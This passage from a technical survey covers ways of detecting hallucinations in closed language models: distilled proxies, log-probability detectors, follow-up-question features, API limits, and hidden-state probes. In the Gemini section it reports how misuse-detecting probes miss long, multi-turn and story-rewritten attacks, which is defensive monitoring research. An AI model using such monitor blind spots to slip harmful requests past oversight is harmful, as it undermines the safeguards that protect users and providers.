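In each round, the proxy answers a batch of prompts, and the group then updates the discriminator twice and the proxy once. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the proxy's answers from the closed model's. In the group's run, the difference in the discriminator's confidence between the two sets of answers shrank to about 0.005.

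A small gap doesn't prove that the proxy encodes the same facts as the target. GPT-2 is poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so it may score a sentence naming Naples and one naming Rome as equally authentic if they are written in the same style.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an ordinary gradient can't pass from the discriminator back to the proxy's weights, and the paper doesn't explain how the group dealt with this. The group also didn't test a proxy trained by imitation alone, so it is unclear whether the discriminator helps.

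### Turning logits into a reliability score

To check a new answer, the operator passes the question and the target's answer through the proxy once. At each token, the method takes the K largest logits, replaces any negative ones with zero, and treats the results α₁ to α_K as amounts of evidence for the K candidate tokens. Formally, they are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. With α₀ as the sum of the αₖ, the method computes two kinds of uncertainty:

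AU = Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

The digamma function ψ behaves like a logarithm for large inputs. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high when the evidence is spread evenly over the candidates, as it may be when a question has several good answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when there is little evidence for any of them. A token's reliability is −AU × EU, and the answer's score is the average reliability of its 20% least reliable tokens. An earlier method, LogTokU, treats a model's own logits as evidence in the same way.

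Suppose K is 2. If both logits are 10, AU is 0.67, EU is 0.09 and their product is 0.06. If both logits are 2, AU is 0.58, EU is 0.33 and their product is 0.19. Ordinary token probabilities are 50% each in both cases, so the score uses information that is lost when logits are converted to probabilities.

The overall level of the logits may not mean anything. The imitation loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't determine that level. Adding 8 to both logits in the second case turns it into the first without changing the loss.

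The results suggest that the level is useful in some cases. Averaged over three question sets with GPT-4 as the target, the evidence score had an AUROC of 0.732, while the entropy of the proxy's token probabilities had 0.702. Most of that advantage comes from TruthfulQA. With Qwen3-32B as the target, entropy did better on the other two sets.

Multiplying AU by EU also hides their separate values. An AU of 2 with an EU of 0.1 gives the same score as an AU of 0.5 with an EU of 0.4. According to the paper, the first case can mean that the model has learned several right answers, and the second that it is overconfident.

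### Results on three targets

Cui and colleagues tested 800 questions from each set. The table gives AUROC for DisAAD and for the best competing method of each kind. The sampling methods draw ten answers per question. They include semantic entropy and EigV, which estimates the number of groups of similar answers.

| Target | Question set | Best sampling method | Best method using the target's own logits or probabilities | DisAAD |
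|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.661 | – | 0.808 |
| GPT-4 | BioASQ | 0.658 | – | 0.699 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.576 | – | 0.689 |
| Llama-2-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.662 | 0.722 | 0.802 |
| Llama-2-70B | BioASQ | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.705 |
| Llama-2-70B | TriviaQA | 0.658 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | – | 0.660 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | – | 0.647 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | – | 0.752 | 0.694 |

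For GPT-4, DisAAD averages 0.732 and the best single sampling method, EigV, averages 0.620. The paper reports this as an 18.2% improvement, which is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 11.3 points. The paper's other headline figure, a 6.7% gain over LogTokU on Llama-2-70B, is an absolute gain, from 0.652 to 0.719.

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy narrowly beats DisAAD for Llama-2-70B, and LogTokU, applied to the target's own logits, beats it by almost six points for Qwen3-32B. The proxy has only three billion weights and probably stores too few obscure facts to score trivia answers well. On BioASQ, DisAAD leads by only one point for Qwen3-32B, well within the paper's margins of error.

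The sampling methods might have performed better if the group had sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.5. They also perform poorly on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.496 on GPT-4's answers, no better than guessing.

On the paper's other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, GPT-4's relative gain is even larger, at 22.9%, but that figure looks unreliable. On Llama-2-70B's BioASQ answers, semantic entropy and the target's token entropy have almost the same AUROC (0.599 and 0.597), yet their precision-recall areas are 0.48 and 0.69. All five sampling methods score below 0.49 on this set, while all the single-answer methods score above 0.67. This measure depends heavily on how common the positive class is, so the group may have scored the two kinds of method on different answers or counted different classes as positive. If the answers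 differed, the AUROC comparison would be less exact too.

### How much distillation adds

The most informative experiment in the paper uses the same three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without distillation. This model was not trained on the target's answers, so its score can reflect only how well an answer fits what it had already learned. The group ran this control only on TruthfulQA.

| Target | Best other method | Undistilled model | DisAAD | Share of the gain from distillation |
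|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.661 (sampling) | 0.778 | 0.808 | 20% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.722 (target's own logits) | 0.780 | 0.802 | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.660 (target's own logits) | 0.723 | 0.748 | 29% |

For GPT-4, the total gain over sampling is 14.7 points. Having a second model read the answer adds 11.8 points, and distillation adds 3.0. The distilled score has a margin of ±2.8 points, so the gain from distillation is uncertain for any one target, although it is positive for all three.

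Most of the proxy's performance on TruthfulQA was there before it was trained on the target's answers, so the paper's account, that the proxy learns whether the target knows the answer, seems to explain little of it. With 100 prompts, the proxy probably learns mostly style. A small model may assign low probability to GPT-4's phrasing even when the facts are right, and learning to imitate GPT-4 would partly correct this. Training the proxy on answers from a different model with a similar style could test this explanation. If the gain stayed the same, it would have little to do with the target's knowledge.

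The control's result may not hold on other question sets. On TruthfulQA, the group counted an answer as correct if BLEURT, an automatic measure of text similarity, scored it above 0.5 against a reference. For the other two sets, the group used a language model to check whether the meaning matched. BLEURT can give unusual wording a low score, and a small model also assigns it low probability, so the two may agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Running the undistilled model on BioASQ and TriviaQA would show whether it still provides most of the gain.

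Increasing the proxy's size beyond three billion weights didn't help. On Llama-2-70B's TruthfulQA answers, distilled proxies with one, three and eight billion weights scored 0.777, 0.802 and 0.780. The largest did no better than the three-billion-weight model without distillation. Cui and colleagues suggest that the largest proxy was overconfident.

### Test questions in the training data

About 50 of the 100 training prompts come from TruthfulQA, which is also the source of the test questions. The appendices describe drawing 800 test questions at random and mention no step that excludes the training prompts. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so if the group followed this description, at least 33 of the 50 must also be in the test.

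The direct effect of the overlap is probably small and may even lower the method's score. The proxy trains on the target's answers, right or wrong, and not on the reference answers. If it learned to rate all 33 overlapping answers (4% of the test) as highly reliable, the wrong ones would rank near the top. A detector's AUROC would then fall from 0.78 to about 0.76, assuming the proportion of correct answers among the 33 is typical.

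The more serious limitation is that every test used a question set that also supplied half of the training prompts. An operator can reproduce this overlap by collecting training prompts from their own traffic, which requires no labels. But the published scores don't measure how a proxy performs on questions unlike those it was trained on.

### Refitting after the target changes

Training a proxy takes few resources compared with training most distilled detectors. It requires about 1,500 answers from the target model, plus the answers to any prompts the filter drops. A customer who would otherwise sample ten extra answers per query makes up for those 1,500 answers after 150 queries. The group ran its experiments on two to four consumer graphics cards.

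The proxy will need regular refitting because providers often replace their models. The GPT-4 version in the study, gpt-4-0613, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models due for retirement. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to follow on December 11, 2026. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although the list shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

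Refitting the proxy requires no labels, but the operator needs some labelled answers from the new target to reset the warning threshold and check that the detector still works. The study didn't test a proxy trained for one target on another, so it is unknown how much performance would drop without refitting. On TruthfulQA, omitting distillation lowered the score by only two to three points, which suggests that an outdated proxy might lose little.

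### Whether providers' terms allow it

Major providers restrict training models on their output, as a proxy requires, though the restrictions mostly concern models that compete with their own. A three-billion-parameter error detector hardly competes with GPT-4, but DisAAD produces it by training a generator to write text indistinguishable from the target model's.

OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 prohibits using output to develop competing models, with an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". The exception applies only if the customer doesn't distribute the models or offer them commercially to third parties. A company that uses a proxy internally as an error detector can reasonably argue that the exception covers it. However, the agreement also prohibits "model extraction", without defining how closely a model must imitate another to count.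 ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, records a newer version dated January 1, 2026, so customers would need to check that the exception still applies. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit extracting output automatically, so collecting the answers through a personal ChatGPT account doesn't avoid the restrictions.

Anthropic's guidance, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, is less favourable to DisAAD. It allows customers to train specialised classifiers and anomaly detectors that don't compete with Anthropic's models, but it prohibits models designed for open-ended text generation and "Using Outputs as training targets for models". DisAAD's imitation loss uses every token of the target model's answers as a training target, so a customer would be wise to get written permission first. A classifier trained to predict whether Claude's answers are wrong would fit the permitted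 uses better, because its training targets would be labels instead of Claude's text.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the service to develop competing models. They also prohibit attempts to extract or replicate any component of the service, and a strict reader could apply this second prohibition to a proxy.

An undistilled open model avoids the problem because it is not trained on the provider's output. It also does not need to be refitted when the target model changes. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, its AUROC is three points lower than the distilled proxy's, but it keeps four-fifths of the proxy's gain over sampling.

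## Detectors built from token probabilities and follow-up questions

Observer and proxy models use only the text a closed model produces. Some interfaces also return the log-probabilities of each token in the answer and of a few alternative tokens. Several groups have trained detectors on these numbers, which requires grey-box access and labelled answers but no hidden states.

### An answer as a time series

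Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat an answer's log-probabilities as a series of measurements over time. For each token they record 20 numbers, the log-probability of the token itself and those of the 19 likeliest alternatives. They then add five derived features:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the token's rank, which is 0 if it was the likeliest choice
- the entropy of the 20 probabilities, −Σ p log p, after rescaling them to add up to 1
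- the same entropy for the 19 alternatives alone
- the change since the previous token in −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the token's own rescaled probability

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1931". The table treats each word as one token and, for simplicity, keeps three probabilities per token instead of 20. The first probability is for the word the model wrote. Every word in this example has rank 0.

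| Token | Probabilities | Average log-probability | Entropy | Entropy of alternatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | −2.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – |
| bridge | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | −2.63 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| opened | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | −1.95 | 0.57 | 0.33 | +0.30 |
| in | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | −2.72 | 0.19 | 0.56 | −0.33 |
| 1931 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | −1.11 | 1.09 | 0.69 | +0.51 |

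The entropy jumps at the year, the detail most likely to be wrong. A single average would hide this jump. The log-probabilities of the five chosen words average −0.27, the same as if every word had a probability of about 0.77.

A high average log-probability indicates that the probabilities are even, but the paper describes it as a sign that the model favours a few tokens. In the example, the average is highest for the year, where the probabilities are most even. The classifier learns how to use each feature, so the results don't depend on the description.

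That classifier is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a memory vector at each step of a sequence. HALT runs it over the answer forwards and backwards, averages the 15% of output vectors with the largest norms, and converts that average into a score. The network has about five million parameters and takes 10 to 25 minutes to train on one A100 GPU.

Shapiro and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for correct ones. Keeping the order of the tokens raised it substantially, from 0.430 for classifiers that used only summary statistics of each answer to 0.670 for the GRU. A forward-only GRU scored 0.600, so detection while the model is still writing would be somewhat less accurate.

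### HALT against text classifiers

Shapiro and colleagues tested HALT on HUB, a benchmark they assembled from existing datasets and divided into ten groups of tasks. The training set has 60,008 answers from four of the groups. The labels cover unsupported statements, false statements and faulty reasoning, so an overall score on HUB mixes faithfulness with factuality.

The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage. HALT-L uses log-probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B and HALT-Q uses those from Qwen2.5-7B. LettuceDetect is the base version of the text classifier in *Grounding Probes*, trained only on RAGTruth. The other text classifier has LettuceDetect's architecture but was trained on the same data as HALT. Asterisks mark groups left out of HALT's training.

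| Task group | Hallucinated | LettuceDetect | Text classifier, same data | HALT-L | HALT-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic reasoning* | 32% | 24.2 | 43.1 | 76.8 | 32.7 |
| Chat | 52% | 41.5 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Code* | 62% | 38.1 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 39.7 |
| Commonsense* | 47% | 41.1 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 41.3 |
| Descriptions of data | 64% | 83.4 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Mathematics* | 72% | 41.8 | 54.1 | 72.7 | 62.9 |
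| Question answering | 29% | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 | 68.8 |
| Summaries | 32% | 59.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 70.8 |
| Symbolic reasoning* | 33% | 33.4 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 49.8 |
| World knowledge* | 80% | 44.5 | 52.8 | 76.9 | 58.5 |
| Average | – | 48.5 | 55.9 | 63.0 | 55.6 |

HALT-L's largest leads over LettuceDetect come from tasks where LettuceDetect failed completely. LettuceDetect scored 24.2 on algorithmic reasoning and 44.5 on world knowledge, exactly what a detector would score by flagging every answer. LettuceDetect had learned to compare answers with a source, and most reasoning problems don't have one.

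The text classifier trained on the same data is a fairer comparison. HALT-L beat it in all ten task groups, and Shapiro and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities are a better signal than text. But HALT-Q lost to the classifier in six groups. The researchers also trained HALT on six other models, and the classifier beat five of the eight versions on average across tasks. They had tuned HALT's settings on Llama-3.1-8B, using validation data from all ten groups, which probably explains part of HALT-L's lead.

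HALT acts as an observer in this test, because the answers came from many sources and Llama or Qwen only reread them to produce the log-probabilities. A customer could do the same with a closed model's text, but would have to run a model about 50 times the size of the text classifier. That customer would also have the observer's hidden states, which seem to carry more information. On RAGTruth, HALT-L had an AUROC of 0.707, while the probe on the same Llama model's hidden states in *Grounding Probes* scored at least 0.879. The comparison isn't exact because that probe was trained only on RAGTruth, but HALT's training data also included RAGTruth.

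A smaller test used answers that Llama-3.1-8B had generated itself. HALT-L had an AUROC of 0.90 on SQuAD but only 0.65 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 0.59 on news summaries. Semantic entropy scored 0.55, 0.78 and 0.47 on the same datasets, but those figures come from another study, which may have labelled the answers differently.

HALT can't be moved from an open model to a closed one without retraining. When Shapiro and colleagues gave HALT-L the log-probabilities from Qwen, its macro-F1 on the pooled test set fell from 0.670 to 0.540. Random verdicts would have scored 0.507. Each new model therefore needs its own detector, and the training answers must be passed through that model to get their log-probabilities.

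### Learning from the output distribution

In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related detector, LOS-Net. They trained it to predict whether a model's answer was correct, so it is an accuracy detector for factual questions. It differs from HALT mainly in taking up to 1,000 probabilities per token and using a small transformer (about one million parameters) instead of a GRU.

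LOS-Net sorts the probabilities at each position from highest to lowest and keeps the first K. It separately records the probability of the token in the answer and that token's rank, calculated as

rᵢ = number of vocabulary tokens with probability above pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the token at position i. The sorted list helps because the same pᵢ can mean different things. A token with a probability of 0.1 may be the likeliest of many weak candidates, or it may be an odd choice when another token had 0.8. The transformer combines these inputs across the whole answer and produces one score.

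The table gives AUROC on HotpotQA (trivia that requires combining facts), a set of questions about film roles, and IMDB, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. "Answer tokens only" is the better of two trained classifiers whose only inputs were the probability and rank of each answer token.

| Model | Test set | Semantic entropy | Answer tokens only | LOS-Net | Hidden-state probe |
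|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 0.677 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Film roles | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | IMDB | 0.624 | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.656 | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | Film roles | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.774 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | IMDB | 0.750 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.81 |

On the two sets of factual questions, LOS-Net trailed the hidden-state probes by only about one point on average. HALT trailed an observer probe on RAGTruth by much more, but the tasks differ. A short factual answer often depends on one or two uncertain tokens, whereas checking a summary means comparing many statements with a source. LOS-Net's large lead on IMDB was in detecting misclassified reviews, which few people would call hallucinations.

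LOS-Net and HALT receive only token probabilities, not the tokens themselves, so both probably share semantic entropy's weakness at detecting confident errors. Neither study tested such errors separately.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also used LOS-Net to detect whether a model had seen a text during training, known as data contamination. The input is the model's probabilities for that text instead of for its own answer. AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for four models on book excerpts, with no book in both the training and test sets. LOS-Net also worked on models it had not been trained on, and in 10 of 12 such transfers it beat every method that didn't use a second model for comparison.

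Hallucination detectors transferred less well. Without further training, LOS-Net did no better on a new model or dataset than simple measures such as the average token probability. After fine-tuning on labelled answers from the new model, it beat a detector trained from scratch in 16 of 18 cases. Earlier training therefore helps, but the operator still has to label answers from each model.

### Asking the model about its answer

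Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries*, obtain their features by asking the model about 50 follow-up questions. One is "Do you think your answer is correct?" and another is "Are your responses free from bias?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. For each question, the feature is

zⱼ = P(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

where x is the original question, a is the model's answer and qⱼ is the follow-up question. The probability counts only "yes" and "no" as possible replies. The group adds the model's stated confidence before and after answering, along with the probabilities of the possible answers or, for open questions, the log-probability of the answer given. A linear classifier then learns from labelled examples to predict whether the answer was correct.

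This approach extends P(True) from one question to many. The table compares the AUROC of a single confidence question, asked after the answer, with that of the full set of features. It also includes a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state, which is unavailable for GPT-4o-mini.

| Question set | Llama-3-70B, hidden state | Llama-3-70B, one question | Llama-3-70B, all features | GPT-4o-mini, one question | GPT-4o-mini, all features |
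|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.712 | 0.798 | 0.953 | 0.606 | 0.665 |
| SQuAD | 0.707 | 0.782 | 0.894 | 0.508 | 0.709 |
| BoolQ (yes-no) | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.901 | 0.686 | 0.778 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.948 | 0.607 | 0.964 | 0.617 | 0.700 |
| HaluEval | 0.597 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.653 |

For three Llama models on the two sets of open-ended questions, Natural Questions and SQuAD, detectors built from follow-up questions outperformed those built from hidden states by 19 to 30 points. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the hidden-state detectors did better in 9 of 15 comparisons.

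The scores on open questions look too high to come from detecting false answers alone. For the smallest Llama, the log-probability of the answer alone scored 0.907 on Natural Questions, far above what such measures achieve in most studies. The format of the answers may be partly responsible. On SQuAD, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a full sentence containing the right name would be marked wrong. Longer answers also have lower total log-probabilities, so a classifier could be detecting verbose answers instead of false ones. The study did not control for length. For a customer of a closed model, GPT-4o-mini's scores of 0.67 and 0.71 are a better guide.

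When Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated passages of ordinary text, the "yes" probabilities still predicted errors, though usually less well. With enough passages, the predictions were sometimes as good as or better than those made with the real questions. The classifier therefore relies at least partly on statistical side effects of the answer, and its success isn't strong evidence that the language model can judge its own answers.

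Training on one question set and testing on another gave mixed results. For Llama-3-70B, a classifier trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions scored 0.896, but one trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD scored 0.793. The single question about confidence scored 0.782 on SQuAD with no training, so the other features added only about 0.01.

If an interface doesn't return probabilities, a customer can estimate them by asking each question k times and counting the replies. The standard error of each estimate is

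√(z(1 − z) / k)

For a true probability of 0.9 and ten replies, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09. Sam and colleagues simulated this sampling by drawing replies from GPT-3.5's known probabilities, and AUROC fell by less than two points. They tested this on HaluEval and a set of toxic comments, where the full method scored only 0.589 and 0.744, respectively. The HaluEval score was already close to guessing, so a small drop there is weak evidence of how sampling would affect a good detector.

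Sampling also removes most of the efficiency advantage. Asking fifty questions and sampling ten replies to each takes 500 requests per answer checked, compared with ten for semantic entropy, although each reply is only one word.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

OpenAI currently provides log-probabilities only when a model doesn't reason before answering. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow reasoning effort to be set to "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities. Its entry for GPT-6.2, released on November 17, doesn't mention them.

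Where OpenAI does return log-probabilities, it has usually capped them at 20 per token. A developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* successfully requested 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano, a non-reasoning model. Support in the GPT-5 series was less reliable. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for more than one. GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An operator who builds a detector on log-probabilities should expect to lose access to them occasionally.

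Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and the reference page lists a log-probability setting that is off by default. In the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A reply confirmed that this interface didn't support them yet, but the thread doesn't cover Gemini's own interface. Customers of Gemini or Anthropic's Claude should check the provider's current list of settings before labelling any training data.

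OpenAI's guide doesn't explain the restriction. One possible reason is secrecy, since Sam and colleagues cite research showing that a model's full logits can reveal details of its design. But the same rule removes the temperature setting, which customers send rather than receive, so secrecy is probably not the only reason.

### What remains usable

HALT and LOS-Net can't run on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An operator could get the log-probabilities these detectors need by switching reasoning off on the OpenAI models that allow it. But the models in Althoubi's tests made more errors without reasoning, and the extra errors could outnumber those the detector catches.

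Limiting the number of alternative tokens matters less. HALT-L's macro-F1 was 0.593 with only the chosen token's log-probability, 0.635 with five values per token and 0.670 with 20. For Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, LOS-Net had an AUROC of 0.718 with ten probabilities per token, one point lower than with 1,000. The ten most likely tokens accounted for over 99% of the probability.

Only the follow-up questions can work with a reasoning model that returns nothing but text. However, the model might reason before each of the 500 short replies, which would make them expensive. Reasoning might also make the replies more uniform, pushing most estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1. None of the three studies tested a model that reasons privately before answering.

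A cheaper variant would ask a different model the questions. OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October 2026, accepts up to 400 questions in one request to GPT-6 Luna, enough for all 50. The features would then reflect GPT-6 Luna's own knowledge instead of the first model's uncertainty. The changelog describes the output as "typed answers" and doesn't mention probabilities. An open model would return exact probabilities for the same questions, but whoever runs it could also train a probe on its hidden states, and the probe would need one pass over the answer instead of 50 follow-up questions.

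## Offering a detector through an external interface

A customer of a closed model cannot obtain its hidden states, but the company that runs the model computes them for every answer. That company could run a probe on them and return a score, or return the hidden states so that customers can train their own probes. If it does neither, a customer can have a third party check the finished text.

| Offer | Who needs the model's internals | What the customer receives | Main costs |
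|---|---|---|---|
| The provider runs the probe | The provider | A score with each answer | The provider labels data, trains the probe and maintains it |
| The provider returns hidden states | The provider and the customer | Vectors with each answer | The provider moves large amounts of data, and the customer labels answers |
| A third party checks the text | Nobody | A verdict or score | A second model processes every answer, usually with a source document |

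### Probes on a production Gemini model

Google DeepMind has already used probes on a closed commercial model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

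The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language model that classifies the same prompts, because they reuse hidden states that Gemini computes anyway. Monitoring every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service.

Most of the difficulty came from inputs that differed from the training data. The group trained its probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on short requests placed inside huge collections of code, on conversations that became malicious over several turns, and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed. The weighted error also counts false alarms, with the most weight on those for ordinary prompts.

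| Classifier | Short attacks | Long prompts | Several turns | Rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Probe chosen by the group | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

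In a prompt that may exceed 900,000 tokens, averaging the token scores dilutes the effect of a short harmful request. Using the highest token score avoids this but causes false alarms. If a probe wrongly gives a high score to one harmless token in a million, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. One probe that used the highest score caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

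The group's chosen design is a compromise. It averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and then takes the highest average:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is a weight that the probe computes for that token, and j runs over the ten tokens ending at position t. This design flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had a slightly lower weighted error (2.38%), but training it cost 22 times as much.

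The full results don't support the paper's opening figure, which presents the probes as more accurate than language models. The chosen probe had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%) but not Flash or Pro (2.21%). The published errors match a weight of 2 on missed attacks, although the paper gives the weight as 5. A weight of 5 would widen the gap between the probe and Flash, with errors of about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash.

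In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error are wide.

### What carries over to hallucination

A detector offered through an external interface should still need little computation. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion. Even scoring every token of an answer adds only about one part in two million to the model's computation.

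The accuracy figures for detecting misuse don't apply to detecting hallucination. A request for malware usually differs in wording from an ordinary request, but a false date looks just like a true one. Kramár and colleagues also monitored only users' input and left the model's output to future work. The best evidence on hallucination still comes from entity probes on open models.

The problem with length probably does apply, so a provider should score short passages of a long report separately.

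A cascade could also make fact-checking cheaper. Checking one long answer by web search cost Obeso and colleagues about $0.70, so checking 1,000 would cost about $700. If a probe sent only the most doubtful 8% to web search, the cost would fall to about $56. Hallucinations are much more common than cyberattacks, so a provider would probably have to send more. Sending 30% would cost about $210.

*DRIFT* (2026) describes how probes that use only the question can run while the model starts writing. Low-risk answers then arrive with no added delay. Sending a risky question to a stronger model or a search tool wastes less time than the first model takes to generate one token.

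### Getting hidden states out of a serving system

A provider that runs its own probe can do the calculation on the same GPU as the model and keep only the score. Returning hidden states is harder because of their size. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, gives the example of four layers of Qwen3-8B for a text of about 8,000 tokens:

8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 268 MB

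The text itself would take about 30 KB. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, therefore doesn't include hidden states in its ordinary response. Since version 0.18, it can save them to a file and return the file's location.

This feature saves hidden states only for the prompt. To score an answer, an operator can send the question and the finished answer together as a new prompt, which takes a second pass through the model.

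An interface designed for probes could return much less data. A hidden state from one layer takes 8 KB, so with one per answer, a customer could train a probe on 2,000 labelled answers after downloading 16 MB.

Extraction can also slow the model down. Serving systems are fast partly because the GPU repeats a fixed sequence of operations without waiting for the main processor, and simple extraction tools interrupt that sequence. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that saves the hidden states of chosen layers for each prompt. Yu, Xiong and colleagues tested vLLM Hook at one request per second in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026). The median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds with the plug-in, compared with 12 to 34 without it.

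Their own tool, DMI-Lib, keeps the copying separate from the model's work:

1. A small operation inside the model copies the chosen hidden state to a reserved area of GPU memory, and the model continues immediately.
2. A separate process moves the copies to the computer's main memory in batches.
3. The software then matches each copy to its request and tokens.

DMI-Lib slowed batch jobs by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderate live traffic by about 6%. The standard hooks in PyTorch, the library most open models are written in, slowed batch jobs by 34% to 60% when users could choose any observation points.

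The connection between the GPU and main memory limits how fast data can be captured, and software cannot remove this limit. When Yu and colleagues captured data at all 325 available points during prompt processing, the processing took about seven to eight times as long. An operator who reaches the limit can make the model wait or leave some answers unscored. The interface should mark unscored answers, because users could otherwise take the absence of a warning as a good sign.

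### Batch size and numerical precision

A provider processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and it may use a lower numerical precision than the probe was trained with. Batch size and precision both affect how the GPU rounds numbers, which slightly changes the hidden states. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for three models with four to eight billion weights. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or legitimate.

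Changing the batch size or precision reversed only 0.076% of verdicts at the end of the prompt, but 2.8% by the 20th generated token. Nearly all these later reversals happened because the model had generated different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, but in only 0.15% of cases where the tokens matched.

Two runs often produce different text because rounding can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size made the two runs diverge by the 20th token in a quarter of cases. With 32-bit numbers, no token or verdict changed.

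Accuracy barely reflects this instability. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out. A provider that tracks only accuracy would miss most of the changes its customers see.

A customer who sends the same question twice may therefore get a warning only once, usually because the two answers differ. The provider should attach each score to the exact text it describes. Khatri also suggests using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or passing the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before probing it.

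These tests used small batches and fairly easy tasks. Hallucination probes separate their two classes less cleanly, so more of their scores will be near the threshold. Accidental mismatches in precision also hurt the performance of the observer probes in *Grounding Probes*, so a provider should test its own configuration.

Many operators also quantise a model, compressing its weights to four bits each. *DECK* (2026) compared hidden states from 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Probes trained separately on the two versions gave matching results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for probes on three 4-bit models. Each probe was trained and tested on ready-made answers from the same dataset, so the scores show that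 compression leaves a usable signal but are weak evidence of accuracy in live use.

### Thresholds and false alarms

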